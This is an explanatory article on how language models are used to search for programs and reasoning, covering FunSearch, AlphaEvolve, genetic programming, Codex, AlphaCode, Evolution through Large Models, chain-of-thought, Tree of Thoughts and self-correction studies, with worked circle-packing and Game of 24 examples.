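# How language models search for programs: generating candidates, scoring them and feeding the results back

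## How a language model searches for programs

Program search with a language model is a way of solving problems whose answers a computer can score. The model writes a short program. Other code runs that program, measures the result and returns the measurement to the model before it writes the next one. The cycle may repeat eight times or a million. Mathematicians have used such loops to construct objects better than any previously known, and engineers at Google have used them to schedule work in data centres and to speed up the training of language models. Google DeepMind built the two best-known systems of this kind, FunSearch (December 2023) and AlphaEvolve (May 2025).

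The model in this search can be wrong most of the time. The method suits only problems with a reliable way to tell the rare good program from the others.

### Hard to find, easy to check

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theory of computing blog Computational Complexity, describes a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking a proposed list of 300 names takes only 44,850 lookups, one for each pair of people, which a computer can do almost instantly. Whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

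FunSearch targets problems with this gap. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), which introduced the system, describes them as "easy to evaluate" though typically "hard to solve". It also reports that the method works best when the check returns a degree of success rather than a yes or no. If every imperfect answer gets the same "no", the results don't show when one program comes closer than the last.

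Circle packing meets both conditions, and researchers often use it to test these systems. In the version used here, from *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), the task is to fit *n* circles, which may differ in size, into a square with sides of length 1 without overlap, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. A solution is a list of three numbers per circle (two coordinates for the centre and a radius). To check it, a computer confirms that each circle stays inside the four walls and that the distance between the centres of any two circles is at least the sum of their radii. With 26 circles, this takes 104 wall comparisons and 325 pair comparisons.

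Finding the 78 numbers is harder than checking them. Even after a year of considerable attention to the 26-circle case, the record listed on Packomania's web page *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* rose from 2.635977 to 2.635983 in the last week of July 2026. Checking a valid packing shows that its sum is reachable, but not whether a better packing exists.

### Why search for a program

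The obvious approach is to search among the solutions themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the problem of finding a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of length four. Local search starts from a random network, adds or removes a link, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats until no single change helps. This takes little compute, but the search can get stuck at a mediocre network that no small change improves.

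The alternative is to search among programs that *produce* a network. A call to a language model costs vastly more than adding a link, so the same money buys thousands or even millions of times fewer attempts. Georgiev and colleagues suggest why the search can still be worthwhile. Many of the best mathematical objects are regular, and regular objects have short descriptions as code. The countless messy networks on which local search gets stuck may correspond to no simple program, so a search through short programs would skip most of them. They consider this explanation likely but have not proved it. The program can be far shorter than the object it generates. For example, FunSearch found an object of more than 200,000 vectors that a program of a few lines generates.

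Some good solutions are irregular. The current record packing of 26 circles, for example, has no symmetry and is unlikely to have a neat formula. In such cases the program can itself search for a solution. Georgiev and colleagues gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best construction it could, and scored the program by what it found. One slow, compute-heavy call to the model then starts a search that may go through millions of constructions using little compute. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *AlphaEvolve* that programs that build the solution directly suit highly symmetric problems, and custom search programs suit the rest.

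### Where the variety comes from

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. More precisely, the model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, a computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a simplified example in which the text is "The dog chased" and only three continuations exist: "cat" with probability 0.659, "ball" with 0.242 and "car" with 0.099. Two independent draws from this distribution differ about half the time.

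A program is usually dozens or hundreds of tokens long, and choosing a different token early on can change everything after it. The same request, made a hundred times, can therefore produce a hundred different programs. A setting called the temperature controls how much they vary. Raising it makes the token probabilities more even, so the model picks unlikely tokens more often.

### The loop

Novikov and colleagues fit one turn of AlphaEvolve's loop into six lines of code. With the filtering spelled out, the general procedure looks like this:

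```
archive = [starting program, with its score and feedback]

while budget remains:
    parents   = choose programs from archive, mostly high-scoring ones
    prompt    = task description + parents + their scores and feedback
    candidate = language model's reply to prompt
    output    = run candidate under a time limit

    if candidate crashed, ran too long or broke a rule of the problem:
        discard it, or keep it only as a record of what failed
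    else:
        score = measure output
        store candidate, score and feedback in archive

return highest-scoring program in archive
```

The user supplies the starting program, which can be very crude. The *archive* stores the programs tried so far and their scores. The loop picks one or more *parents* from the archive, which are the programs the model will see and modify. The simplest rule is to always pick the program with the best score, but many systems add some randomness, because a program with a slightly lower score may be easier to improve. *OptiArena* (2026), a test of whether models can improve game-playing programs, usually picks the best program but chooses at random with probability 0.2.

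The language model, acting as the *proposer*, then replies with a new program or with edits to the old one. The resulting program is a *candidate* until the loop has run and scored it.

The *evaluator* runs, checks and scores each program. It is ordinary code that the user normally writes before the search begins, and its score is the search's only definition of success. If an evaluator for circle packing checked whether the circles overlapped but not whether they stayed inside the walls, two huge circles placed far apart would get a very high score, and the search would keep them.

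Systems handle failed programs differently. FunSearch threw away programs that ran out of time or memory or returned invalid output. *OptiArena* keeps invalid attempts in its archive. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) give code that raises an error a score of 0.0, but they include the traceback, Python's report of where the error occurred, in the feedback to the model.

The *budget* is whatever limit ends the search. *Organon* (2026) counts it in attempts: the search begins with a starting program, may generate at most *B* candidates from a set of admissible programs, and aims for the highest possible best score among them, as measured by a function *f*. Other units are just as common. Gideoni and colleagues used dollars when they searched for mathematical results ($20 per problem), evaluations when they designed systems built from several model calls, and hours in machine-learning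 competitions. The choice of unit affects any comparison between methods, because one that needs few evaluations can still need many expensive calls to the model.

The remaining part is the *search space*, the set of solutions that the loop could reach. It is limited by the problem statement, the evaluator and any part of the program that the user has fixed in advance. The search space is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the pseudocode. An example with two circles shows how much it matters.

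### Two circles in a square

Suppose the starting program puts two equal circles side by side:

```
def pack():
    # x, y and radius of each circle
    return [(0.25, 0.5, 0.25),
            (0.75, 0.5, 0.25)]
```

The circles touch each other and the walls, the arrangement passes the evaluator's checks, and the score is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Changing the radii can't improve this score as long as both centres stay at the same height. If the radii add up to *s*, the centres can be at most 1 − *s* apart horizontally, and they must be at least *s* apart, so *s* can't exceed 0.5. If a user fixed the height of both centres at 0.5 and let the model change only the other numbers, no model could score above 0.5.

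Placing the two circles along the diagonal leaves room for larger ones. Suppose the next candidate puts circles of radius 0.3 at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7). Both fit inside the walls, and their radii add up to 0.6. But the distance between the centres is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.566, which is less than 0.6, so the circles overlap and the candidate is invalid.

Evaluators commonly return a score of 0 for any candidate that fails. In a prompt for the 26-circle problem, alfredclwong (2025), a blogger, told the model that packings with overlaps, packings that cross the boundary and programs that run out of time would all score 0. This rule is simple and easy to defend, but it gives the diagonal candidate, which contains the right idea, the same score as a program that never finished, and a lower score than the side-by-side arrangement, which is a dead end.

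The feedback can also describe what went wrong, for example "the circles overlap by 0.034". This is *structured feedback*, meaning any information beyond a single score. Its form depends on the problem. Yang and Shi showed the model the cases a program failed, each with the input, the wrong output and the expected answer. *OptiArena* reports separately on whether the program obeyed the rules, how well it played and how fast.

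The size of the overlap determines how much the circles must shrink. Taking a little over 0.017 off each radius, to 0.2828, makes the packing valid with a score of 0.5656, well above the starting program's. This leaves a small gap between each circle and its two nearest walls. Moving both circles into their corners frees space between them, so they can grow until they touch again, at a radius of about 0.2929 each.

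This is the best possible result, and the proof is short. Two circles whose radii add up to *s* can have centres at most 1 − *s* apart in each direction, which makes at most √2(1 − *s*) along the diagonal. They must be at least *s* apart. So *s* ≤ √2(1 − *s*), which rearranges to

*s* ≤ √2 / (1 + √2) ≈ 0.5858.

Packomania lists the same value, to twelve decimal places, for two circles. The argument also covers unequal circles. For example, a circle of radius 0.5 in the middle of the square and one of radius 0.0858 in a corner reach the same maximum.

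Even here a program has a small advantage over a list of numbers. If the list gives the rounded radius 0.2929 and centres at (0.2929, 0.2929) and (0.7071, 0.7071), the circles overlap by about 0.00003. The evaluator described in alfredclwong's prompt allows an error of one billionth, so it would reject this list but accept a program that calculates the radius from √2.

### The model as a search heuristic

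A heuristic is a rule of thumb for deciding where to look when a search can't cover everything. A search for programs needs one because the 95 printable characters on a keyboard can form roughly 10³⁹⁵ different texts of 200 characters, about the length of a very short program. FunSearch sampled on the order of a million programs for its published results. Gideoni and colleagues ran a comparable system for 500 to 800 rounds on a budget of 20 dollars per problem. Any search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, so its results depend almost entirely on which ones it tries.

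The language model chooses which programs to try. Almost no random string of characters is a working program, but a model trained on large amounts of human code mostly writes programs that run. It also tends to try what a programmer might try. In a circle-packing problem, for example, it might put circles in the corners, vary their sizes or call a standard optimisation routine. The parent programs and feedback in the prompt also affect which programs it is likely to write. In most systems a fixed rule picks the parents, but in some recent ones the model picks them, as in *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026).

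(The vocabulary can confuse. Georgiev and colleagues use "search heuristic" for the programs that their system writes, the ones that get 100 seconds to hunt for a construction. The model is a heuristic one level up, for finding those.)

The model is a heuristic, so it may never propose the one idea that a problem needs, and a long run without improvement doesn't show that the best possible solution is already in the archive. If the evaluator is sound, a bad guess wastes only a model call and some computing time.

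## Before 2023: random mutation, repeated sampling and filtering

Researchers searched for programs long before language models could write them. They made random edits to programs, which took almost no computation but almost never helped. From 2021 language models produced far better candidates. At first, the model wrote many programs and tests filtered out most of them, but researchers did not feed the results back to the model. In 2022 a team at OpenAI combined the two approaches by having a language model make the edits.

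### Genetic programming

The older approach is genetic programming, which takes its vocabulary from biology. The Stanford computer scientist John Koza describes it in *Genetic Programming* (1997). The user lists the building blocks, such as addition, multiplication, the input variables and some constants. A computer combines these at random into thousands or millions of programs, runs each one on a set of test inputs and gives it a score, called its fitness. Nearly all of the programs do very badly, but the better ones are more likely to become parents of the next generation, a step called *selection*.

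New programs arise in two ways. *Mutation* deletes a random part of one parent and grows a random replacement. *Crossover* swaps parts between two parents. In Koza's example the parents are

0.234Z + (X − 0.789)  and  ZY × (Y + 0.314Z).

Swapping 0.234Z in the first for (Y + 0.314Z) in the second gives the children

(Y + 0.314Z) + (X − 0.789)  and  ZY × 0.234Z.

The swap always exchanges complete subexpressions, so the children are valid programs as long as every building block can accept the output of every other. Division, for example, has to be redefined to return some number, such as 0, when the divisor is 0. The cycle then repeats for dozens to thousands of generations.

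Genetic programming already has an archive, parents and an evaluator, but it proposes new programs without any information about what they are for.

### Why random edits rarely help

Random edits break programs less often than one might expect. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) deleted, copied and swapped random pieces of 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of the edits left the program passing all its tests, and the lowest rate for any program was 21.2%. Some edits are obviously harmless, such as swapping two steps whose order doesn't matter.

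Selection needs improvements, though, and harmless edits only occasionally produce them. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and made 5,000 harmless variants of each. For eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the bug, but finding a small repair this way takes many variants.

The odds get much worse when a repair needs several changes together. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution through Large Models*, tested this on a function that reports whether an odd number of its four input bits are 1:

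```
def parity(b1, b2, b3, b4):
    bit_sum = sum([b1, b2, b3, b4])
    return bit_sum % 2
```

The program had up to five bugs. The first four each misnamed a variable in the sum (`c1` for `b1`, and so on), and the fifth changed the 2 in the last line to a 3. Each attempt had to fix all the bugs in a single edit. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and with five bugs it failed in all 100,000 attempts. A small language model could fix all five in one edit.

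The comparison somewhat favors the model. The model could read the function's description and received the instruction "Fixed bugs", neither of which random mutation can use. The test also allowed only one step, so random mutation could not fix one bug, keep the result and then fix the next. Still, the comparison isolates what a language model adds, which is the ability to make several changes that fit together.

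### Codex and the value of more samples

The first language models that wrote code reasonably well did so without a loop that fed results back to them. Codex was a GPT model with 12 billion parameters that OpenAI trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of the training data, already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem describes a function in words and has about eight tests on average. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

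Chen and colleagues reported results as *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* samples is correct. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *N* in place of *k*, this is also the success rate of *best-of-N sampling*, which draws *N* candidates independently from the same prompt and keeps the best. This assumes that the evaluator identifies a correct program if there is one among them.

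In practice *p* is unknown. Chen and colleagues drew *n* = 200 samples per problem and counted the number *c* that were correct. The obvious next step is to put *c*/*n* into the formula in place of *p*, but this gives too low a figure on average. They used a different estimate:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain no correct program. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share that contain at least one.

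Suppose *p* is really 1 in 200 and *k* is 100. The true pass@100 is then 1 − 0.995^100, or 0.39. About 37% of the time, a batch of 200 samples will contain no correct program, and both methods will give 0. To be right on average, an estimate must therefore be above 0.39 in some other cases. When exactly one sample is correct, half of all groups of 100 contain it, so the second method gives 0.5. The obvious method gives only 0.39, and its average is too low.

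Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred (the paper's abstract gives 70.2% for a hundred). If every problem had been equally hard, ten samples would have solved 97% of them, but difficulty varied widely. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single sample succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. More samples make little difference on the first problem and quickly solve the second, but the third needs about 600 samples for a 95% chance of success.

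Drawing more samples helps only if the samples differ. For a smaller version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 when drawing one sample and 0.8 when drawing a hundred. A higher temperature makes the programs more varied but each one less reliable, which is acceptable when only one of the hundred has to be right.

Extra samples also help much less without tests to select among them. A version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% with a hundred samples and the tests to select among them. When Chen and colleagues instead selected the sample whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model, it solved 44.5%.

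*Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) compared GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on Codex, with published results for genetic programming and found that the two performed about equally well on standard benchmark problems. But Copilot was much more practical, because genetic programming took too long, usually needed a huge number of hand-labelled test cases and often produced bloated code that was hard to understand.

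Hernandez, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, compared a genetic programming system with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 25 tasks. Together the two solved 23, including several that only one of them solved. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that random variation can still find programs from input-output examples, without a description of the task.

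### AlphaCode: a million samples and ten submissions

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) took sampling much further. They applied DeepMind's AlphaCode to programming contests, where competitors read a long problem description with only one or two example tests and write a program that must pass hidden tests within a time limit. Li and colleagues allowed AlphaCode ten submissions per problem, so it had to reduce a huge number of samples to ten without seeing the hidden tests.

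It did this in three steps:

1. **Sampling.** The model wrote up to a million programs per problem. To make them more varied, Li and colleagues asked for half in Python and half in C++, and put randomly chosen difficulty ratings and topic labels in the prompt.
2. **Filtering.** The system ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed, which was about 99% of them. This could still leave tens of thousands. For about one problem in ten, no program passed.
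3. **Clustering.** A second model wrote new test inputs. The system ran the surviving programs on these and grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest.

The third step works even though nobody knows the right outputs for the new inputs. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because programs can be wrong in many different ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike and so form large groups. With a one-billion-parameter model and a million samples per problem, clustering raised the share of problems solved from 24.2% to 28.4%.

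With clustering, the largest model solved 21.0% of the problems in one test set from a thousand samples each, 26.2% from ten thousand, 31.8% from a hundred thousand and 34.2% from a million. We would expect a gain of only a few percentage points per tenfold increase if the chance of success per sample varies by many orders of magnitude between problems, since ten times as many samples allow the model to solve problems about ten times as hard. Progress by sampling alone therefore takes a great deal of computation. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, so a better model could reach the same solve rate with far fewer samples.

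Li and colleagues also entered AlphaCode in simulated versions of ten recent contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average, it ranked in the top 54.3%.

Codeforces used its own tests to judge those entries. The public benchmarks of the time were less reliable. Li and colleagues took 50 HumanEval problems that one of their models had apparently solved and checked one accepted program for each by hand. About 30% of the programs were wrong, so Codex's scores probably count some incorrect programs as correct too. For their own benchmark, Li and colleagues generated many more tests, which cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. Many programs that were correct but too slow still passed.

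These scores are now out of date. GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval, and by late 2026 models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *CodeForge-MA* (October 2026), a paper on code generation, still uses the same estimator for pass@*k*.

### When keeping partial progress pays

AlphaCode generated each program without using information from earlier ones, so if an early program got half the problem right, later ones couldn't build on it. Whether this matters depends on how the solution breaks down into parts.

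Suppose a solution needs three improvements, and each candidate has an independent 1 in 100 chance of containing each one. The chance that a single candidate contains all three is (1/100)³, so sampling takes about a million candidates on average. A loop can look for one improvement at a time. It finds the first after about 100 candidates, makes that program the parent, and then needs about 100 more for each of the other two, or about 300 in total.

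More generally, if a solution needs *m* improvements and each has probability *p*, sampling takes about 1/*p*^*m* candidates and the loop about *m*/*p*:

| Chance of each improvement | Improvements needed | Candidates, all at once | Candidates, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2.5 | 3 | 16 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 2.5 | 10 | 9,500 | 25 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 |

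The first two rows are close to something Chen and colleagues measured. They asked Codex for functions that chain simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. At such rates, a loop helps little on a three-step problem but a great deal on a ten-step one.

The calculation relies on three strong assumptions. Each improvement must raise the score by itself, whichever of the others are already in place. In that case, a loop that accepts whichever improvement turns up first does better than the table suggests, needing about 184 candidates for the last row. The proposer must also keep the old improvements while it adds new ones. Finally, the chances of getting each part right must be independent. If a model that has the right idea tends to get all three parts right together, complete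 solutions are much more common than one in a million.

The first assumption fails most often. If two changes help only in combination, neither raises the score on its own. The loop then doesn't select for either one alone and, like sampling, has to find both at once.

Feeding results back to the model in a loop sometimes has no advantage over repeated sampling. A model that writes the complete solution once in 50 tries needs 50 samples on average to find it, and has a 95% chance of finding it within 149. These samples can all run at the same time, whereas a loop must wait for a result before building on it. Better models succeed more often per sample, so a problem that once needed a loop may later need only a few dozen samples. This is why Gideoni and colleagues later compared loops with repeated sampling at equal cost.

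Before language models were used to search for programs, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured the gain from keeping partial progress. It searched for programs, built from basic mathematical operations, that can learn from data. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million was good enough. An evolutionary search with random edits succeeded five times as often as random sampling for the same number of evaluations. This gain is far smaller than those in the table, partly because Real and colleagues counted at most one success per evolutionary run.

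Evolution's advantage over random sampling grew as the tasks became harder. On data with more complicated relationships, random sampling found nothing, while evolution rediscovered a small neural network and the standard method for training it. Real and colleagues attribute the difference to intermediate discoveries that served as "stepping stones". Their search could rely on random edits because each processor core tested thousands of programs per second.

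### Evolution through Large Models

Lehman and colleagues replaced the random edits with a *diff model*, a language model trained on changes that programmers had made to files on GitHub. Programmers usually attach a short message describing each change, and the model learned to predict the change from the original file and the message. To mutate a program, the system gave the model the program and one of three messages, chosen at random, such as "Changed make_walker function" or "Small change to make_walker function".

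The programs described two-dimensional robots made of masses and springs, and each robot was scored by the distance it travelled in a simulation. According to Lehman and colleagues, the model's training data contained no such robots, but the programs were in ordinary Python, which the model could already write well. The system did not need the user to choose a special set of building blocks for each problem, as genetic programming usually requires.

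The archive followed a method called MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a few features that describe what kind of solution a candidate is, separately from how good it is. For the robots these were height, width and mass. Lehman and colleagues divided each feature into 12 ranges, giving a grid of 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 cells, each of which holds at most one program. The search then repeats four steps:

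1. Pick an occupied cell at random and take its program as the parent.
2. Ask the model to change the program.
3. Run the new program, and measure its features and its score.
4. Find the cell that matches its features. If the cell is empty or its current program has a lower score, put the new program there. Otherwise discard it.

A slow, heavy robot can therefore survive as long as it is the best of its size and weight, even if smaller robots travel much further. This helps when the search has to go through a worse solution to reach a better one.

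In the example of two circles in a square, a search that starts from the side-by-side pair and keeps only the best program would discard two circles of radius 0.2 on the diagonal, because they score 0.4 and the side-by-side pair scores 0.5. If one feature is the angle of the line between the centres, MAP-Elites keeps the diagonal pair in its own cell, and later edits can enlarge the circles until they beat the side-by-side pair. Mouret and Clune report that the best solution MAP-Elites finds is often better than the best from searches that aim only for a high score, though they describe their experiments as preliminary. The method depends on the user choosing features that separate promising approaches from dead ends.

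Each run of the robot experiment began with one simple program and tested 1,024,000 changes. Most runs ended with nearly every cell of the grid full. Runs that began with a program for a square robot filled the grid more slowly, because the heavier designs needed loops or repeated function calls that the starting program didn't have. Lehman and colleagues then trained the diff model further on changes that had been accepted into the grid. The retrained model produced better robots and more changes that ran without errors.

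One starting program, which arranged the masses in a circle, led to some of the highest scores. But its descendants tended to move chaotically, in ways that seemed to work only on flat ground, the only terrain in the simulation. Lehman and colleagues left these runs out because they were collecting varied examples to train another model to design robots for different terrains.

This approach also worked with models that weren't specially trained on edits. On the parity function, general OpenAI models given the buggy code and a suitable prompt or instruction did better than the diff model. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) used ordinary code models on the same robot task, with one or several existing programs in the prompt. Prompting with one program amounts to mutation and prompting with several to crossover, except that the model writes a new program in the style of the examples instead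 of cutting and pasting pieces of them. About 30% of the new programs from a six-billion-parameter model produced valid robots. Later that year, FunSearch applied the same combination of a general code model and an archive to open problems in mathematics.

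## 2022 and 2023: reasoning as search over text

AlphaCode and the robot experiments searched through complete programs, which a computer could run and score. In 2022 and 2023 researchers also applied sampling, selection and repeated revision to reasoning written in ordinary language. A computer can't run a partial argument to score it, so in much of this work the language model had to judge its own text, which it often did badly.

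### Chain-of-thought and majority votes

When a language model starts its reply to a maths problem with the answer, it has no intermediate results to work from. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out the steps first, so it can use them to produce the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write out their reasoning before answering by putting worked examples in the prompt. Each example has a question, some reasoning and an answer. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the format with a problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The worked solution states that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer. With eight examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a record on GSM8K, a collection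 of grade-school maths problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that had extra training and a separate checker for its answers.

One wrong step in a chain of thought can lead to a wrong answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method of sampling several chains for the same question and returning the most common final answer. Like AlphaCode's clustering, this works because correct solutions agree while mistakes tend to differ. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Accuracy was 76.7% with one chain, 82.5% with a vote of three, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine.

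Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its chains and one particular wrong answer in 40%. Sampling more chains then makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. With a reliable test for correctness, one correct chain would be enough, and nine chains would include at least one 96% of the time. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, but two correct programs rarely match character for character.

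### Tree of Thoughts

When a chain of reasoning goes wrong only in its last step, sampling discards the good steps along with the bad one. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) splits the reasoning into steps, called thoughts, and searches over them. Its main test was the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each number once. Each thought is one operation, so every solution has three thoughts.

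The right size for a thought depends on the task. A thought must be small enough for the model to generate varied options, and large enough for it to judge whether the thought helps. In a crossword, a thought is one word, and in a writing task it is a plan for the whole passage.

Yao and colleagues generated thoughts in two ways. They sampled long thoughts, such as plans, independently because these differ anyway. Short thoughts would keep repeating, so the researchers prompted the model to list different options in one reply. The model then rated the partial solutions, either one at a time or by comparing several and voting for the most promising. In the Game of 24, it tried a few combinations of the remaining numbers and labelled each partial solution "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The researchers sampled each rating three times to reduce noise.

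A conventional search algorithm decides what to do with the ratings. For the Game of 24 this was breadth-first search, which advances all the surviving partial solutions one step at a time:

```
states = [the four starting numbers]

repeat 3 times:
    options = next steps the model proposes from each state
    ratings = the model's rating of each option
    states  = the 5 options with the best ratings

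return the solution from the best-rated state
```

The table shows some steps that the model might propose for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, and how it might rate them, in a smaller search that keeps two options per level.

| Level | Numbers | Proposed step | Numbers left | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | maybe |
| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | maybe |
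| 1 | 4, 9, 10, 13 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | sure |
| 2 | 4, 4, 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | impossible |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | sure |
| 2 | 6, 9, 13 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 13, 15 | impossible |

The search correctly drops 4 + 9 after the first level, since no combination of the remaining numbers, 10, 13 and 13, makes 24. Both surviving branches lead to 4 and 6, which gives the solution (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. A chain of thought that started with 4 + 9 could not have undone that step. About 60% of GPT-4's chains had already failed after the first step.

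Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 games that people find relatively hard:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Up to 10 revisions, with a check of the equation each time | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers, chosen by a checker | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains, chosen by a checker | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 1 option per level | 45% |
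| Tree of Thoughts, keeping 5 options per level | 74% |

A hundred chains contained a right answer in 49% of games, but the vote picked it out in only 9%. (Correct answers written in different ways may have split the vote.)

The fairest comparison for Tree of Thoughts is with the best of 100 chains, because the costs were similar, and the tree solved far more games. Yao and colleagues report $0.74 per game for the tree and $0.47 for the chains. However, the tree generated slightly fewer tokens, and at the prices implied by their other figures it should have cost about half the reported amount, which is still comparable to the cost of the chains.

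The game has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of operations, and a short conventional program can try them all in well under a second. Solving it doesn't require a language model, but the experiment is evidence about how to search with one. The gain was small where chain-of-thought already worked well. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 scored 86% with chain-of-thought and 90% with a simple tree.

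Yao and colleagues also tried using the weaker GPT-3.5 for either proposing or rating, and found that the quality of the proposals mattered more than the quality of the ratings. The tree search solved 64% of games when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 rated, 31% when the models were swapped, and 19% when GPT-3.5 did both.

### Pruning by opinion

Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for 5 × 5 crosswords, which follows the most promising option as far as it goes. After each new word, the model judges whether every remaining clue still has a possible answer that fits the letters already in place. If it considers any clue impossible, the search abandons everything that would have followed from that word (*pruning*), goes back a step and tries the next option.

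The search with backtracking got 60% of words right and solved 4 of 20 puzzles. Chain-of-thought prompting got 15.6% of words right, and the search without backtracking got 20%.

Pruning helped on average but also removed correct solutions. GPT-4 treated "agend", an obsolete word, as a misspelling of "agenda", so the search would prune a grid that contained it. When Yao and colleagues turned pruning off, the search got fewer words right overall, but it reached correct solutions to three puzzles that it had failed to solve with pruning. It submitted only one correct grid, because its rule for choosing the final answer didn't select the others. Asking for a rating several times doesn't help, since a model that doesn't recognize a word will probably reject it every time.

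### Asking the model to criticise itself

Tree of Thoughts extends partial solutions, whereas *Self-Refine* (2023) completes an attempt and then revises it. It uses one model, three prompts and no extra training. The first prompt is for an attempt, the second for feedback on it and the third for a revision based on that feedback. The last two steps repeat until a stopping condition is met. In one example, the model criticises a slow program it has written and then makes it faster.

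In *Reflexion* (2023), the model writes a short summary of outside feedback, such as a report that an attempt failed, and the summary goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised success by 22 percentage points on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The gains were 20% on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and up to 11% on HumanEval. Some later program-search systems also use written reflections.

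Huang and colleagues found that such gains depended on the outside information. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the official one, while in the other the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | Stopping when correct | No outside information, two rounds |
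|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Access to the official answer can produce large gains without any useful criticism. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. Two random guesses among the four remaining options would fix half of those errors, raising accuracy to about 88%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

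When GPT-3.5 reviewed its GSM8K answers without seeing the official ones, it changed about a quarter of them, and it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. It had started with about three right answers for every wrong one, so to break even it had to fix wrong answers at about three times the rate it spoiled right ones. Huang and colleagues also tried several wordings of the review prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy fell with all of them.

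Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of *Self-Refine*'s experiments. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't make clear that all of them were required. The model was asked about missing concepts only at the feedback step. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the first attempt covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than the revised versions had in the original experiment. Revision then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

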